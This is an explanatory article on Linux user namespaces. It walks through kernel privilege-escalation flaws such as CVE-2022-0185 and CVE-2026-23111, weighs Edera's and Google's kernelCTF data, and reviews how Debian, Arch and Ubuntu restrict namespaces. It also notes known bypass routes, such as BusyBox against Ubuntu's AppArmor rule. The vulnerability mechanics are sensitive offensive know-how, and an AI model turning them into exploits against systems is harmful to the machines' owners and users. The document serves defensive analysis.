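Kernel developers have long known that user namespaces expose more of the kernel to attack. In March 2016 Andy Lutomirski listed undiscovered mistakes in the rules for user namespaces, a larger attack surface, and new ways for users to exhaust the machine's resources as concerns. Lutomirski doubted that developers would ever fully deal with the attack surface. Kees Cook, who worked on security for Chrome OS, called the change in attack surface "_substantial_" and wanted a way to turn user namespaces off for the whole machine (Cook, 2016, *Thoughts on tightening up user namespace creation*).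 In a mailing-list discussion, Biederman (2024) agreed that user namespaces had "undoubtedly enlarged" the attack surface for unprivileged users, but wrote that how much and how seriously was open to debate.

The two flaws below are in code that developers wrote after user namespaces became available to ordinary users, so the risk is not limited to older code written when only root could call it.

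### CVE-2022-0185: a length check that stopped working

When someone mounts a filesystem, they can pass it options as text. For filesystems that don't support a newer interface, the kernel collected these options in a buffer the size of one memory page, usually 4,096 bytes. Before adding an option, it compared the option's length, *len*, with the remaining space. It refused the option if

*len* > 4096 − 2 − *size*

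where *size* was the number of bytes already in use. If *size* was 4,095, the right-hand side should have been −1. But the kernel did the calculation with unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative, so the result wrapped around to an enormous positive number. No option was longer than that, so the kernel accepted it and wrote past the end of the buffer. The fix avoids the subtraction by checking whether *size* + *len* + 2 is more than 4,096.

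This code dates from 2019, and reaching it required CAP_SYS_ADMIN. According to the public disclosure posted by jch (2022), an attacker needed that capability only in their current namespace, so any user who could create a user namespace could get it and then take over the machine.

The rule that stops namespace root from mounting disk filesystems did not prevent the attack, because the kernel processed the mount options before applying that rule. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0185* suggests mitigating the flaw by disabling user namespaces on machines that don't run containers.

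### CVE-2026-23111: an inverted check in nf_tables

An nf_tables firewall groups its rules into chains. It can also have maps, which send packets to different chains based on properties such as their address. A catch-all entry in a map handles packets that match no other entry. The kernel counts the references to each chain and does not delete a chain that still has any.

nf_tables applies changes in batches. If part of a batch fails, the kernel has to undo the rest. When it undoes the deletion of a map, it must reactivate the map's entries and restore the counts for the chains they point to.

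The check that decided which catch-all entries to reactivate was inverted. The kernel skipped the inactive entries, which needed restoring, so a chain's reference count could end up too low. If the count fell to zero, a user could delete the chain while the map still pointed to it, and the kernel would then use memory it had already freed. An attacker who controls what the kernel puts in that memory next may be able to take control of the kernel.

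According to Paganini's *CVE-2026-23111* (2026), Oliver Sieber of the security company Exodus Intelligence found the bug in early 2025 and developed it into a full local privilege escalation. Kernel developers fixed it on 5 February 2026 by removing one exclamation mark, which reverses a condition in the C programming language. FuzzingLabs, another security company, has also published an analysis of the flaw.

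The bug was fairly new. NVD's *CVE-2026-23111* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists affected kernel versions starting at 6.1.36 and 6.4.1, both from mid-2023. In their notes on the fix, the developers trace the mistake to an earlier change in how nf_tables handles references from maps. According to a write-up copied by OffSeq, that change was itself a security fix.

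To exploit the bug, an attacker had to be able to run code on a machine with an affected kernel version that had user namespaces and nf_tables enabled. The attacker also needed CAP_NET_ADMIN in the user namespace that owned their network namespace.

An ordinary user doesn't have that capability on the host, but can get it by creating a user namespace and then a network namespace. The netfilter check that Biederman relaxed in 2012 then succeeds, as designed, and the request reaches nf_tables. Fasano and Westphal (2026) say in the notes on the fix that an unprivileged user could exploit the bug this way.

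Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23111* (2026) rates the flaw as moderate and calls access through user namespaces "the paranoid scenario". That seems to understate the risk, since Sieber had built a working exploit and many systems let ordinary users create user namespaces.

Blocking the creation of user namespaces leaves the bug in place but changes who can reach it:

| Who sends the request to nf_tables | Passes the CAP_NET_ADMIN check? |
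|---|---|
| Alice, directly on the host | No |
| Alice, in a user namespace and network namespace she created | Yes |
| Alice, if she cannot create a user namespace | No |
| Alice, if she can create one but gets no capabilities in it | No |
| A program in a container with CAP_NET_ADMIN over the container's network | Yes |
| Root on the host | Yes |

The fourth row shows how Ubuntu 24.04 treats programs it doesn't recognise, as the AppArmor developer Johansen (2024) explained in the same discussion as Biederman. This approach blocks the program's access to nf_tables just as effectively, provided the program has no other way to get the capability.

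In the fifth row, an administrator gives a container CAP_NET_ADMIN so that it can run a VPN or its own firewall, and the program inside can then reach nf_tables without creating a namespace. The database in Alice's rootless container, which has no capabilities, would first have to create nested namespaces.

Red Hat instead recommends preventing the nf_tables module from loading. This stops everyone from reaching the code, including containers with CAP_NET_ADMIN, but it isn't practical on a machine that uses nf_tables for its own firewall. The only complete solution is a fixed kernel, and Red Hat released its first ones on 6 April, two months after the fix. During those two months, a machine that denied ordinary users capabilities in new namespaces still ran the faulty code, but Alice could not have carried out Sieber's attack from her account.

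## How many privilege escalations have depended on user namespaces?

CVE-2026-23111 is one of many flaws that an ordinary user can exploit only after creating a user namespace. The security company Edera has catalogued about 40 from 2020 to 2025, though some of the entries are doubtful. The catalogue leaves out flaws that needed no namespace, so it can't show what share of privilege escalations depended on one. Of 13 local privilege escalation flaws made public in 2025 and 2026, five need a user namespace, two probably do, four apparently don't, and two are unclear.

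### What Edera measured

Edera first tested which of 40 kernel operations a program could reach from an unprivileged container running on Linux 6.18 in Amazon's Kubernetes service. The program could reach 8 without a new user namespace and 27 inside one. The newly reachable operations included mounting some filesystems, opening packet sockets, creating network bridges and sending instructions to nf_tables.

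Edera advertises this as a 262% increase in attack surface, which is the 21 newly reachable operations divided by the original 8. The net increase, from 8 to 27, is 238%. Since 8 plus 21 is 29, two operations that worked outside the namespace must have failed inside it. One of them was creating another user namespace.

Neither percentage means much, because both weight every operation equally. Changing a process's root directory counts as much as creating an nf_tables chain, although nf_tables is a large subsystem with a long record of serious bugs. A different list of 40 operations would have given a different percentage.

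Edera tried to create 20 types of virtual network device from inside a namespace. Nine attempts succeeded, and the other 11 failed but still reached the code specific to their device type. The kernel loaded more than 15 modules in the process. Edera also set up a complete firewall and then stress-tested nf_tables without crashing the kernel.

Some operations counted as reachable even though they failed, such as the nf_tables probes, which returned an "invalid argument" error. Counting them is a fair way to measure attack surface because the kernel had already let the requests past the permission check and started to interpret them.

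The test container was allowed to create a user namespace. Many containers are not, because Docker's default seccomp filter blocks this, as Edera points out. The results also don't cover a Kubernetes pod that runs in a user namespace but can't create one. Such a pod has only the capabilities that the runtime leaves it, which normally don't include CAP_NET_ADMIN or CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The data support stopping containers from creating their own user namespaces, which a cluster can do with a seccomp filter while still giving each pod a namespace. Edera instead presents the data as a reply to the Kubernetes documentation, which expects user namespaces to mitigate some future vulnerabilities.

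### Edera's catalogue of past flaws

Edera then looked for Linux kernel flaws from 2020 to 2025 that involved user namespaces, and sorted them by subsystem.

| Part of the kernel | What it does | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Netfilter, including nf_tables | Filters packets | 18 |
| eBPF | Runs small programs that users load into the kernel | 6 |
| Filesystems and mounting | Stores files and builds the file tree | 5 |
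| Other networking | | 4 |
| io_uring | Lets programs submit many file and network operations at once | 3 |
| Other | | 6 |

The rows add up to 42, although Edera mostly writes "forty".

A bigger problem is that Edera is inconsistent about what it counted. In one place it describes flaws for which user namespaces were a prerequisite "or substantially lowered the exploitation barrier", but elsewhere it says that all of them required user namespaces. The difference matters to an administrator because denying user namespaces stops an attack if the flaw requires them. If they only make the attack easier, for example by giving the attacker more ways to arrange the kernel's memory, somebody may find a technique that works without them.

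The six eBPF flaws are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. In Edera's test, loading an eBPF program failed both with and without a user namespace, so creating a namespace doesn't expose that code. On older kernels, ordinary users could often load some eBPF programs, but they didn't need a namespace for that either. The three io_uring flaws are also doubtful entries, because a program normally needs no capability to use io_uring. Without these two groups, the catalogue has 33 flaws. Some of the nine may still belong in it, but Edera names only four of the catalogue's flaws in its text, so readers can't check.

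Edera sells virtual-machine isolation, so it has a commercial interest in a long list, but the 18 netfilter flaws in particular are plausible because nf_tables requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. Edera dates one of them to 2021, five to 2022, eight to 2023 and four to 2024.

Two of these flaws, CVE-2023-32233 and CVE-2024-1086, became well known. CVE-2023-32233 let an attacker use memory that nf_tables had already freed, and public exploits appeared within days of the announcement. In an Openwall mailing-list thread from that month, *New Linux kernel NetFilter flaw gives attackers root privileges* (2023), Tobias Heider suggested that allowing only approved programs to create user namespaces could "drastically reduce the impact of similar bugs". CVE-2024-1086 made nf_tables free the same memory twice. According to Edera, its public exploit worked 99.4% of the time and could break out of a container. Edera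 also says that attackers have used CVE-2022-0185, the flaw in mount-option handling, to escape from real Kubernetes containers.

User namespaces have clearly made many bugs exploitable. But the catalogue includes only flaws with some connection to user namespaces. To work out what share of all privilege escalations depended on them, someone would also have to count the escalations that didn't involve them.

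### What Google pays for

Google's kernelCTF programme pays researchers for working Linux exploits and treats user namespaces separately. Google first offered a $20,000 bonus for exploits that don't need user namespaces in February 2022, under an earlier version of the programme. It did this because, as Vela explained in *Roses are red, Violets are blue* (2022), the default seccomp policy for containers stops those without CAP_SYS_ADMIN from creating user namespaces, so exploits that depend on them fail in those containers. Google's test machines allowed user namespaces, so its staff checked by hand whether each exploit could work without them.

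Google pays the bonus for these exploits because they work against more of the containers it cares about. Vela doesn't say that they are harder to write.

Under its kernelCTF rules, Google pays a base reward of $21,337 for an exploit against a recent long-term support kernel. It adds $10,000 if the exploit is reliable, $20,000 if the flaw was previously unknown and $20,000 if the exploit doesn't use user namespaces, for a total of $71,337. For Container-Optimized OS, the system on which Google runs customers' containers, the reward is $21,000 if the exploit uses neither user namespaces nor io_uring, and half that if it uses either.

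These rules name Linux 6.1 as the current target and 6.6 as the next, which dates the text to around 2024. The bonus seems to have remained in place since then. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) reports that Google paid $92,337 for GhostLock, a flaw that needs no user namespace. That equals the full $71,337 plus the $21,000 for Container-Optimized OS.

The published exploits could support a better count than Edera's. Google requires researchers to explain why their exploit uses namespaces and to separate the code that triggers the flaw from the code that exploits it. A reader of the write-ups could therefore distinguish flaws that need a user namespace from exploits that merely use one.

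Even so, the resulting share would partly reflect Google's rules. The bonus encourages researchers to look for flaws that need no namespace, and Google pays only for the first successful submission against each long-term support version. Google also disables nf_tables on that target from Linux 6.6 onwards, which removes the subsystem with the most entries in Edera's catalogue.

A controlled comparison would avoid some of these problems. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents can exploit known vulnerabilities, takes some of its kernel flaws from kernelCTF and can allow or block the creation of user namespaces. Testing an agent on the same flaws under both settings would show how often blocking namespaces changes its results.

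### The flaws of 2025 and 2026

The table sorts recent flaws by whether an ordinary user on the host, with no capabilities there, needs a user namespace to exploit them. It includes one remote flaw, NFS2ROOT, for comparison. Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws, which have separate rows because the answer differs between them.

| Flaw | Kernel code | Needs a user namespace? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-38617 | Packet sockets | Yes |
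| CVE-2026-23111 | nf_tables | Yes |
| pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331) | Traffic control | Yes |
| CVE-2026-53264 | Traffic control | Yes |
| Open vSwitch flaw, July 2026 | Virtual network switch | Yes |
| Dirty Frag, IPsec flaw (CVE-2026-43284) | IPsec encryption | Probably |
| Fragnesia | IPsec encryption | Probably |
| DirtyClone (CVE-2026-43503) | Same components as Dirty Frag | Unclear |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | Networking | Unclear |
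| Dirty Frag, RxRPC flaw (CVE-2026-43500) | RxRPC network protocol | No |
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Interface to the kernel's cryptography | No |
| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | Locks between threads | No |
| CVE-2026-64300 | Performance monitoring | Apparently not |
| NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362) | NFS file server | No, the attack is remote |

GhostLock is the clearest case of a flaw unrelated to namespaces. It is in the code that lets threads wait for a lock, which ordinary programs use all the time. When the kernel fails to move a waiting thread from one lock to another, it has to erase the record of what that thread was waiting for. The kernel erased another thread's record instead, so the waiting thread kept a pointer to memory that the kernel would soon reuse.

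Nebula Security turned a flaw that had been in Linux since 2011 into a privilege escalation and container escape that worked 97% of the time. Kernel developers fixed the flaw in April 2026. The attacker needs no capability, so denying user namespaces doesn't prevent the attack.

Linux keeps recently used file contents in memory, in the page cache. Four of the other flaws (Copy Fail, pedit COW, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia) let an ordinary user change the cached copy of a file that they are only allowed to read. If the file is a setuid-root program, the attacker can become root without changing the file on disk. But each flaw is in different kernel code, so the attacker needs different permissions to reach it.

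Copy Fail is in AF_ALG, an interface that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code. Dahlman (2026) recalled in *CVE-2026-31431*, a message to the kernel mailing list, that AF_ALG doesn't check credentials at all. A developer who signs as Eric suggested making it require CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which would be pointless if it already did. An ordinary user can therefore reach the flaw directly.

Pedit COW is a bug in the part of traffic control that edits packet headers. The kernel should make a private copy of the data before changing it, but it set the size of the copy before calculating exactly where the edit would go, so some edits landed outside the copy, as Debian's *CVE-2026-46331* explains. According to Antipov (2026), in *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли*, an attack requires that the kernel can load the packet-editing module and that ordinary users can create user namespaces, because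 the attacker needs CAP_NET_ADMIN.

Dirty Frag involves two flaws. One is in ESP, the part of IPsec that encrypts packets. Setting up IPsec requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, so an ordinary user probably needs a user namespace to exploit this flaw. The other is in RxRPC, a protocol for a distributed file system called AFS, and trackr.live describes that flaw as "namespace-free".

Denying user namespaces would stop Dirty Frag only if an attacker needs both of its flaws. *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* (Tok, 2026) describes a chain and says that neither flaw is reliable enough alone. But Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) calls the flaws independent and warns that disabling only one of the affected components leaves the other exploitable. Ubuntu's account fits better with Tok's remark that the two flaws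 cover each other's blind spots. If Ubuntu is right, a machine that denies user namespaces but can load RxRPC is still vulnerable.

Fragnesia was disclosed six days after Dirty Frag. The disclosure, quoted by James (2026) in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, describes it as a separate bug in the same IPsec code with the same temporary fix. Fragnesia probably needs a user namespace for the same reason as Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw. It is less clear whether DirtyClone needs one. Stanescu (2026), in *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available*, says only that it affects the same components as Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, and those include both the IPsec code and other code.

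It is unclear whether exploiting ZDI-CAN-33367 requires user namespaces. The flaw is in code that the fix for Dirty Frag missed, and it had no CVE number when its exploit became public in October 2026. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig expected a restriction on user namespaces to block the exploit. TuxCare, which supports Linux systems, had not confirmed this, but it used the exploit to become root on Ubuntu 26.04, which restricts user namespaces by default. Either TuxCare's machine didn't apply the restriction, the exploit got around it, or the flaw doesn't need a namespace.

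Tests on many distributions, reported in a July 2026 post on Openwall's security mailing list, suggest that the Open vSwitch exploit depends on a user namespace. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, a researcher describes CVE-2026-53264 and CVE-2026-64300. The researcher first reached CVE-2026-53264, the traffic control flaw, through requests that only the host's real root may make, but other requests led to the same faulty code and accepted CAP_NET_ADMIN from a user namespace. Exploiting CVE-2026-64300, the performance monitoring flaw, requires an Intel processor, a physical machine and a permissive system setting. The researcher doesn't list user namespaces as a requirement.

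NFS2ROOT is a remote attack that doesn't depend on user namespaces or require an account on the machine. The kernel's NFS server, which shares files over a network, mishandled requests from clients that had not logged in. OpenSec's *NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362)* (2026) demonstrated that anyone who could connect to the server could potentially become root on it.

Denying user namespaces to ordinary users would therefore have stopped at least five of the 13 local flaws, and probably seven, but four would have remained. This is a small sample of flaws that got attention, so I would not use it to estimate a percentage for the whole kernel.

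 Publicity may also favour flaws that need no namespace, since they work on more machines.

An attacker needs only one flaw that works. A machine that denied user namespaces but had no fix for Copy Fail was open to attack from 29 April 2026, when that flaw became public. Denying user namespaces does reduce how often administrators face an emergency. They had to act on Copy Fail at once whatever their namespace policy, but those who already denied user namespaces could wait for a tested update for pedit COW.

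### AI tools and the rate of discovery

Edera's catalogue covers years when finding a kernel flaw usually took an expert a long time. AI tools have since made the search much easier. Edera says that skilled researchers found every flaw in the catalogue, often after weeks or months of reading code by hand. But according to Vela, the automated testing tool Syzkaller was the first to find CVE-2022-0185, one of the four flaws that Edera names.

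The STAR Labs researcher was an intern who had never worked on the Linux kernel. With AI, the intern found the traffic control flaw and two exploitable flaws in performance monitoring. AI also helped write a program demonstrating the traffic control flaw and make the exploit faster. The finished exploit worked in all ten runs on a laptop. The intern was surprised by how good AI was at finding bugs, but also found that it had blind spots and made reasoning mistakes, so human judgement was still crucial, especially for fine-tuning.

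The intern had prepared the exploit for TyphoonPwn, a hacking contest in May 2026, but never got to use it because three of the eleven entrants in the Linux category won all the prizes before the intern's turn. Someone else turned out to have reported the same flaw, which was two or three years old, two days before the contest. This didn't surprise the intern much, because AI had found the flaw without much extra context.

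Similarly, two parties found the 12-year-old NFS2ROOT bug within about five weeks of each other. Jérémy Jean of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, sent kernel developers a fix on 17 August 2026. OpenSec's AI tool, Antara, found the bug on 21 September and built a working exploit with no human involvement.

GhostLock had gone unnoticed for even longer before VEGA, Nebula Security's AI bug-finding tool, found it. *Dirty Frag*, an article about the later flaws, reports that another AI tool, Xint Code, found Copy Fail within an hour. It credits the discovery of Dirty Frag to manual auditing by the researcher Hyunwoo Kim, so people are still finding serious flaws without AI.

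These cases suggest that several people or tools can now find the same old bug at nearly the same time, which makes it riskier to assume that an unpublished flaw is still secret. They don't measure how much faster discovery has become.

Edera predicts that the next 40 flaws "will not take five years". That seems likely, but user namespaces may not account for the same share of privilege escalations as before. A catalogue of past flaws partly reflects where people looked. Edera says that researchers noticed the route through user namespaces to nf_tables around 2021 and 2022, just before its count of netfilter flaws rose. A tool that can search the whole kernel with little effort may find more flaws in code that nobody had examined for years, and GhostLock and Copy Fail show that every user can reach some of that code.

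Faster discovery could also use up the supply of old bugs, if developers fix them faster than they introduce new ones. Defenders have these tools too. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has built one called Redhound to look for logic flaws. But fixes can introduce new flaws, as happened with CVE-2026-23111, so it would be rash to count on nf_tables running out of bugs.

Denying namespaces also covers nf_tables flaws that nobody has found yet, so the case for it doesn't depend on predicting any of these numbers. As with CVE-2026-23111, the restriction matters most between the publication of a fix and the update that installs it. The fix for pedit COW appeared on a public mailing list in late May 2026, described as an ordinary fix for data corruption. According to Antipov, the flaw received its CVE number on 16 June and a working exploit followed within a day. Anyone who recognised the security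 flaw from the fix in May, with or without AI, would have had weeks to attack machines whose administrators had no warning.

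## How have Linux distributions restricted user namespaces, and what broke?

Most Linux distributions now let ordinary users create user namespaces with every capability inside. Debian, Red Hat and Arch used to block this, but browsers, Flatpak and containers came to depend on it. Since 2024, Ubuntu has let any program create a user namespace, but only programs that Ubuntu or the administrator has approved get capabilities in it. This has broken some applications, including parts of Ubuntu's own desktop.

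### Switches for the whole machine

At first, the standard Linux kernel had no setting to stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces. A distribution could leave the feature out of its kernel or add its own switch. Debian added `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone`. When it is set to 0, only a process with root privileges can create a user namespace.

The upstream developers, who maintain the kernel that distributions build on, never accepted this switch. Simon McVittie (2024), a Debian developer, wrote on Openwall's security mailing list that it came from patches upstream had already rejected, so Debian expected that submitting it again would waste time and goodwill. McVittie is not a kernel developer and was reporting this second-hand.

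In January 2016, Daniel Micay (2016) told kernel developers that Arch Linux would leave out user namespaces until there was a way to disable them for ordinary users, because its kernel maintainers would not carry a long-term patch. In March, Andy Lutomirski wrote on the kernel mailing list that Red Hat Enterprise Linux had also disabled the feature, Ubuntu required CAP_SYS_ADMIN for it, and Cook periodically proposed an upstream setting to control it.

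Upstream later added a different control, a per-user limit on user namespaces that administrators set through user.max_user_namespaces. *sysctl knobs for user namespaces*, by the Arch user rabidporpoise (2026), describes it as a compromise after Biederman objected to a patch for more precise control. Unlike Debian's switch, setting the limit to 0 also stops root from creating user namespaces. On rabidporpoise's machine, UPower, a power management service, worked with Debian's switch at 0 but would not start with the limit at 0.

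The limit is also awkward to restore. Its default depends on the machine's memory, so a distribution can't ship a configuration file that resets it. Ben Hutchings, who maintained Debian's kernel, raised this in Debian's *Bug#898446* in April 2020. He didn't want to carry Debian's patch forever, and proposed setting the old switch to allow unprivileged user namespaces, deprecating it, and telling administrators to use the upstream limit instead.

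Debian has let all users create user namespaces since Linux 5.10, which it packaged in December 2020. In the kernel package's notes, Debian wrote that the benefits of more widespread sandboxing "probably" outweighed the risk. By the Debian 11 release notes, it was "now confident" that they did. McVittie (2021), in *Bug#991426*, had suggested that the release notes recommend the upstream kernel's limit on user namespaces, which Red Hat also used. The published notes include that recommendation and a warning that web browsers, Flatpak and GNOME desktop thumbnails won't work with the limit at 0.

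Arch changed its approach earlier. In a 2014 discussion, Arch Linux's *FS#36969*, one participant said that Arch didn't add features through patches and that anyone who wanted a switch should get it accepted upstream. But in June 2019, users noticed that kernel 5.1.8 included Debian's switch, set to allow user namespaces. In the forum thread *Unprivileged User Namespaces enabled by default in kernel 5.1.8 ?* (2019), one user complained that usability had probably taken priority over security. Arch's alternative hardened kernel still sets the switch to 0.

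| Distribution | Default in the past | Can ordinary users create user namespaces now? | Do they get capabilities inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 and later | Root only | Yes | Yes |
| Fedora | Allowed from early on | Yes | Yes |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | Disabled as of 2016 | Yes | Yes |
| Arch, standard kernel | Disabled until 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Arch, hardened kernel | Root only | No | No |
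| Ubuntu 24.04 and later | Root only as of 2016, allowed by 18.04 | Yes | Only in approved programs |

The evidence for the Fedora and Red Hat rows is thin. The Fedora row is based on a remark in trackr.live's *Ubuntu's userns Mediation Is a Tripwire, Not a Wall*. The Red Hat row is based on a US defence hardening guide, STIG Viewer's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026). Its instruction to set the limit to 0 suggests that the default is higher.

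### How Ubuntu's restriction works

Ubuntu also had the all-or-nothing switch, but found it useful only in emergencies because using it broke desktop environments, Flatpak and container tools. In 2023 Ubuntu announced a replacement that uses AppArmor to decide which programs can use unprivileged user namespaces. It cited a Google report in which 44% of exploits needed these namespaces. The proportion is similar among the 2025 and 2026 flaws in the previous section.

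The restriction first appeared in Ubuntu 23.10, where users had to turn it on. In that release, a program without permission could not create a user namespace at all. Ubuntu planned to enable the restriction by default in an update to 23.10 but waited until 24.04. The change entered the development version of 24.04 on 13 December 2023. During testing, AppArmor developer John Johansen said the team was working on a more flexible revision that would support some of the programs the first version broke.

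The revised version, which 24.04 uses, works like this when Alice runs a program that asks for a user namespace:

1. AppArmor looks for a profile that matches the path of the program's file, such as /opt/google/chrome/chrome for Google's browser.
2. If the profile includes a permission called "userns", the program gets its namespace with the usual capabilities.
3. If the program has no profile, the kernel still creates the namespace, but it also puts the program under a special profile called unprivileged_userns, which denies it every capability.
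4. Any program started from there remains under the special profile as well, so it can't regain capabilities by starting an approved program.
5. If the special profile isn't loaded, the kernel refuses to create the namespace.

Under step 3, an unapproved program can run inside a user namespace but can't mount filesystems or configure a network there. Processes that already have CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host are exempt.

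For most approved programs, the profile only grants the permission. Writing a profile that properly confines a program as large as a browser is a lot of work, so Ubuntu added an "unconfined" type of profile, under which AppArmor allows everything. Chrome's profile is of this type and serves only to mark Chrome as approved.

Paths identify programs reasonably well as long as only root can write to them. Alice can't replace the file in /opt/google with her own program, for example. But AppArmor doesn't recognize the same copy of Chrome in her home directory, and approving a path there would achieve little because any program running as Alice could replace the file. Ubuntu acknowledged from the start that its list might never be complete, and asked developers to supply profiles with their software.

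Other distributions can't simply copy Ubuntu's design. Johansen (2024) explained that AppArmor in the standard kernel could already refuse namespace creation, but lacked the step that moves a program to another profile and Ubuntu's default behaviour for programs without a profile. Ubuntu had hard-coded that behaviour in its own kernel and planned to contribute a cleaner version upstream. Six months later, valoq (2024) asked in *Restricted userns* how to use the feature outside Ubuntu, and could find neither Ubuntu's setting nor any documentation.

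Ubuntu 26.04, released in April 2026, keeps the restriction. Ubuntu's overview of the release's security changes lists no changes to it, though ServeTheHome reports that the release adds AppArmor profiles to confine many more applications. In the 24.04 discussion, Johansen had said that Ubuntu would gradually tighten its approach by turning some of the "unconfined" profiles into ones that restrict applications, and perhaps by asking users to approve exceptions. Ubuntu 26.04 has AppArmor prompts that ask users for permission, but they cover applications packaged as snaps and are still experimental.

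An administrator can also disable the restriction by accident. *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, a 2025 explanation by Ubuntu's security team, notes that LXD, Canonical's container manager, turns the restriction off completely while running.

### Why bwrap was a special case

bubblewrap's program, bwrap, builds a sandbox and then starts whatever program the user names inside it. Ubuntu Desktop includes it by default. If Ubuntu had given bwrap the same kind of profile as Chrome, an attacker could have used bwrap to start an exploit with full capabilities in a new user namespace. Georgia Garcia, in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, gives this as the reason for refusing it a profile, and for refusing one to unshare, a standard command that starts a program in new namespaces.

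Ubuntu applied this reasoning inconsistently. It gave BusyBox, a general-purpose shell that can start other programs, an unconfined profile because it couldn't predict how people would use the shell. BusyBox then became one of the known ways to bypass the restriction.

When Ubuntu refused bwrap a profile, it hurt the programs that depend on bwrap for safety. GNOME uses bwrap when making thumbnails, so that a malicious image that exploits a decoder bug gets control only of the sandbox. Flatpak could still start because Ubuntu gave it its own profile, but smaller applications that called bwrap directly had no such exception. OMG! Ubuntu (2024) listed Wike, a desktop Wikipedia reader, among the affected software in a June article about a coming fix.

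The solution was a more restrictive profile for bwrap. It lets bwrap use capabilities while setting up the sandbox, but removes them from the program bwrap starts. An image decoder still works because it doesn't need to mount filesystems or configure a firewall. An exploit started through bwrap gets a namespace but has no capabilities in it.

In its 2025 explanation, Ubuntu suggested this profile as an option for experienced administrators and said that later updates would include it in the AppArmor package. It warned that the profile could also apply to other programs that use bwrap, such as Flatpak. Bwrap became much harder to do without in Ubuntu 26.04, which switched image loading in around 700 packages to glycin, a library that decodes images in a bwrap sandbox.

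### What else broke

Before releasing 23.10, Ubuntu searched its whole software archive for code that creates user namespaces and checked which programs did so when run by an ordinary user. Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications* lists nearly 30 packages that needed a profile, including Podman, Buildah, Flatpak, LXC, the Thunderbird mail client, and the Qt component that lets applications display web pages. Ubuntu couldn't fully work out how a few packages used the feature, so it gave every relevant program in them a profile.

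Docker's background service runs as root and Firejail, a sandboxing tool, is setuid root, so neither needed a profile. The restriction therefore affected only tools that had stopped relying on root.

The archive search couldn't find software that people install from elsewhere. In December 2023 Ubuntu added profiles for a dozen popular applications, including Visual Studio Code, Slack, Signal, Discord, Steam and 1Password. Developers of less popular software had to notice the problem themselves. Martin Pitt was testing the server management tool Cockpit on a development version of 24.04 when he found that its desktop mode no longer started. Cockpit runs its web server and a browser together in a user namespace, and Pitt called this isolation "absolutely crucial for its security". Johansen replied that the breakage was intended at this stage, while Ubuntu was still listing the programs that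 use the feature. He said either Ubuntu or Cockpit could ship a profile.

This remedy did not work for portable applications. Some developers include a copy of bubblewrap in an archive that users can unpack anywhere, usually in their home directory, so a profile has no fixed path to match. The advice in a Launchpad exchange about this problem was to turn off the restriction for the whole machine during installation, which would let one application's installer remove the protection from every other program. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also had trouble with its sandbox on Ubuntu.

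In September 2025 the restriction broke a daily test image of Ubuntu Desktop, which runs from a USB stick without installation (Johansen, 2025). The wallpaper didn't load because glycin couldn't start bwrap, and a service that collects usage statistics also failed. The error messages show that AppArmor was enforcing the restriction but couldn't find the unprivileged_userns profile, so the kernel refused to create any namespace for these programs, as in step 5 above.

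Johansen preferred a fix that disabled only the user namespace restriction and kept a related AppArmor protection. On 16 September the developers disabled the restriction on live images, according to Launchpad. The exception is sensible for a temporary system, but it also shows how easily the restriction can fail when one file is missing.

In January 2026, a user hit the same error when trying to run rootless Podman in a Fedora 43 container, managed by Incus, on an Ubuntu 24.04 server. Ubuntu has an AppArmor profile for Podman, but AppArmor treated the container's programs separately from the host's and found no profile in the container. Johansen (2026), in *Need assistance with DENIED userns_create for non-root podman inside an Incus container*, told the user to write a profile for the container allowing user namespaces, or else to disable the restriction. Many people in this position will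 probably disable it, because that takes one line of configuration, while writing a profile takes some knowledge of AppArmor.

### Kernel bugs or setuid-root bugs

People who want to deny user namespaces to ordinary users argue that this keeps those users away from a large amount of risky kernel code. Opponents reply that without user namespaces, sandboxes need setuid-root programs to work.

McVittie describes the choice as a trade-off between two attack surfaces. Setting Debian's switch to 0 blocks various attacks on the kernel, but bubblewrap and Chromium's sandbox must then be setuid root, and a bug in either could let an ordinary user become root. Setting it to 1 lets them run without privilege, but their users then rely on a larger part of the kernel being secure.

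Both setuid-root bwrap and user namespaces have exposed systems to security bugs. Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* lists two bugs, CVE-2016-8659 and CVE-2020-5291, that could give an ordinary user root through a setuid-root copy of bwrap. It also lists a kernel flaw, CVE-2016-3135, that an attacker couldn't exploit on a machine that denied user namespaces. A setuid-root bwrap disables some features for safety, which breaks some applications, including the Flatpak version of Chromium.

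Arch's hardened kernel relied on setuid-root programs instead of unprivileged user namespaces. In July 2019, Eternal (2019) reported in *FS#63295* that Flatpak no longer worked with this kernel because Arch's package no longer made bwrap setuid root. The fix was to make such programs setuid root again. Michal Svoboda (2021) later asked in *FS#69164* to see the risk analysis behind this, since an attacker who exploits an extra setuid-root program gets complete control.

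Although some distributions restrict unprivileged user namespaces, Apptainer, a container system for supercomputers formerly called Singularity, has used them by default since version 1.1.0. For years before that, it relied on a setuid-root program. Dave Dykstra (2022) points out in *Apptainer Without Setuid* that this program also exposed the kernel. It had the kernel mount an image file that the user owned and could change while the kernel was reading it. Kernel filesystem code can't safely handle every such change, although Dykstra knew of no public attack that exploited this. An ordinary program outside the kernel now reads the image.

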